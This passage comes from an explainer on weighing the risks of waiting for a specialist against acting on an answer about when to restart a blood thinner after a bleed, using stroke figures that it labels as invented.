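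Waiting for an expert can also harm patients. Suppose our patient can't see a specialist until 60 days after the proposed restart date. Based on the invented stroke figures from earlier, 1,000 such patients would have about nine extra strokes while they waited. The delay would also prevent some bleeds, but nobody knows how many, so the specialist's better judgement may or may not be worth the wait.

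What the patient does with the answer matters as much as how reliable it is. If the answer is that ten days is a reasonable time to restart, the patient can safely phone the clinic and ask why nobody has discussed restarting. If the answer is wrong, the call wastes a few minutes. Restarting the leftover tablets at home on the same advice could cause another bleed, and no doctor would know that the patient was taking the drug again.
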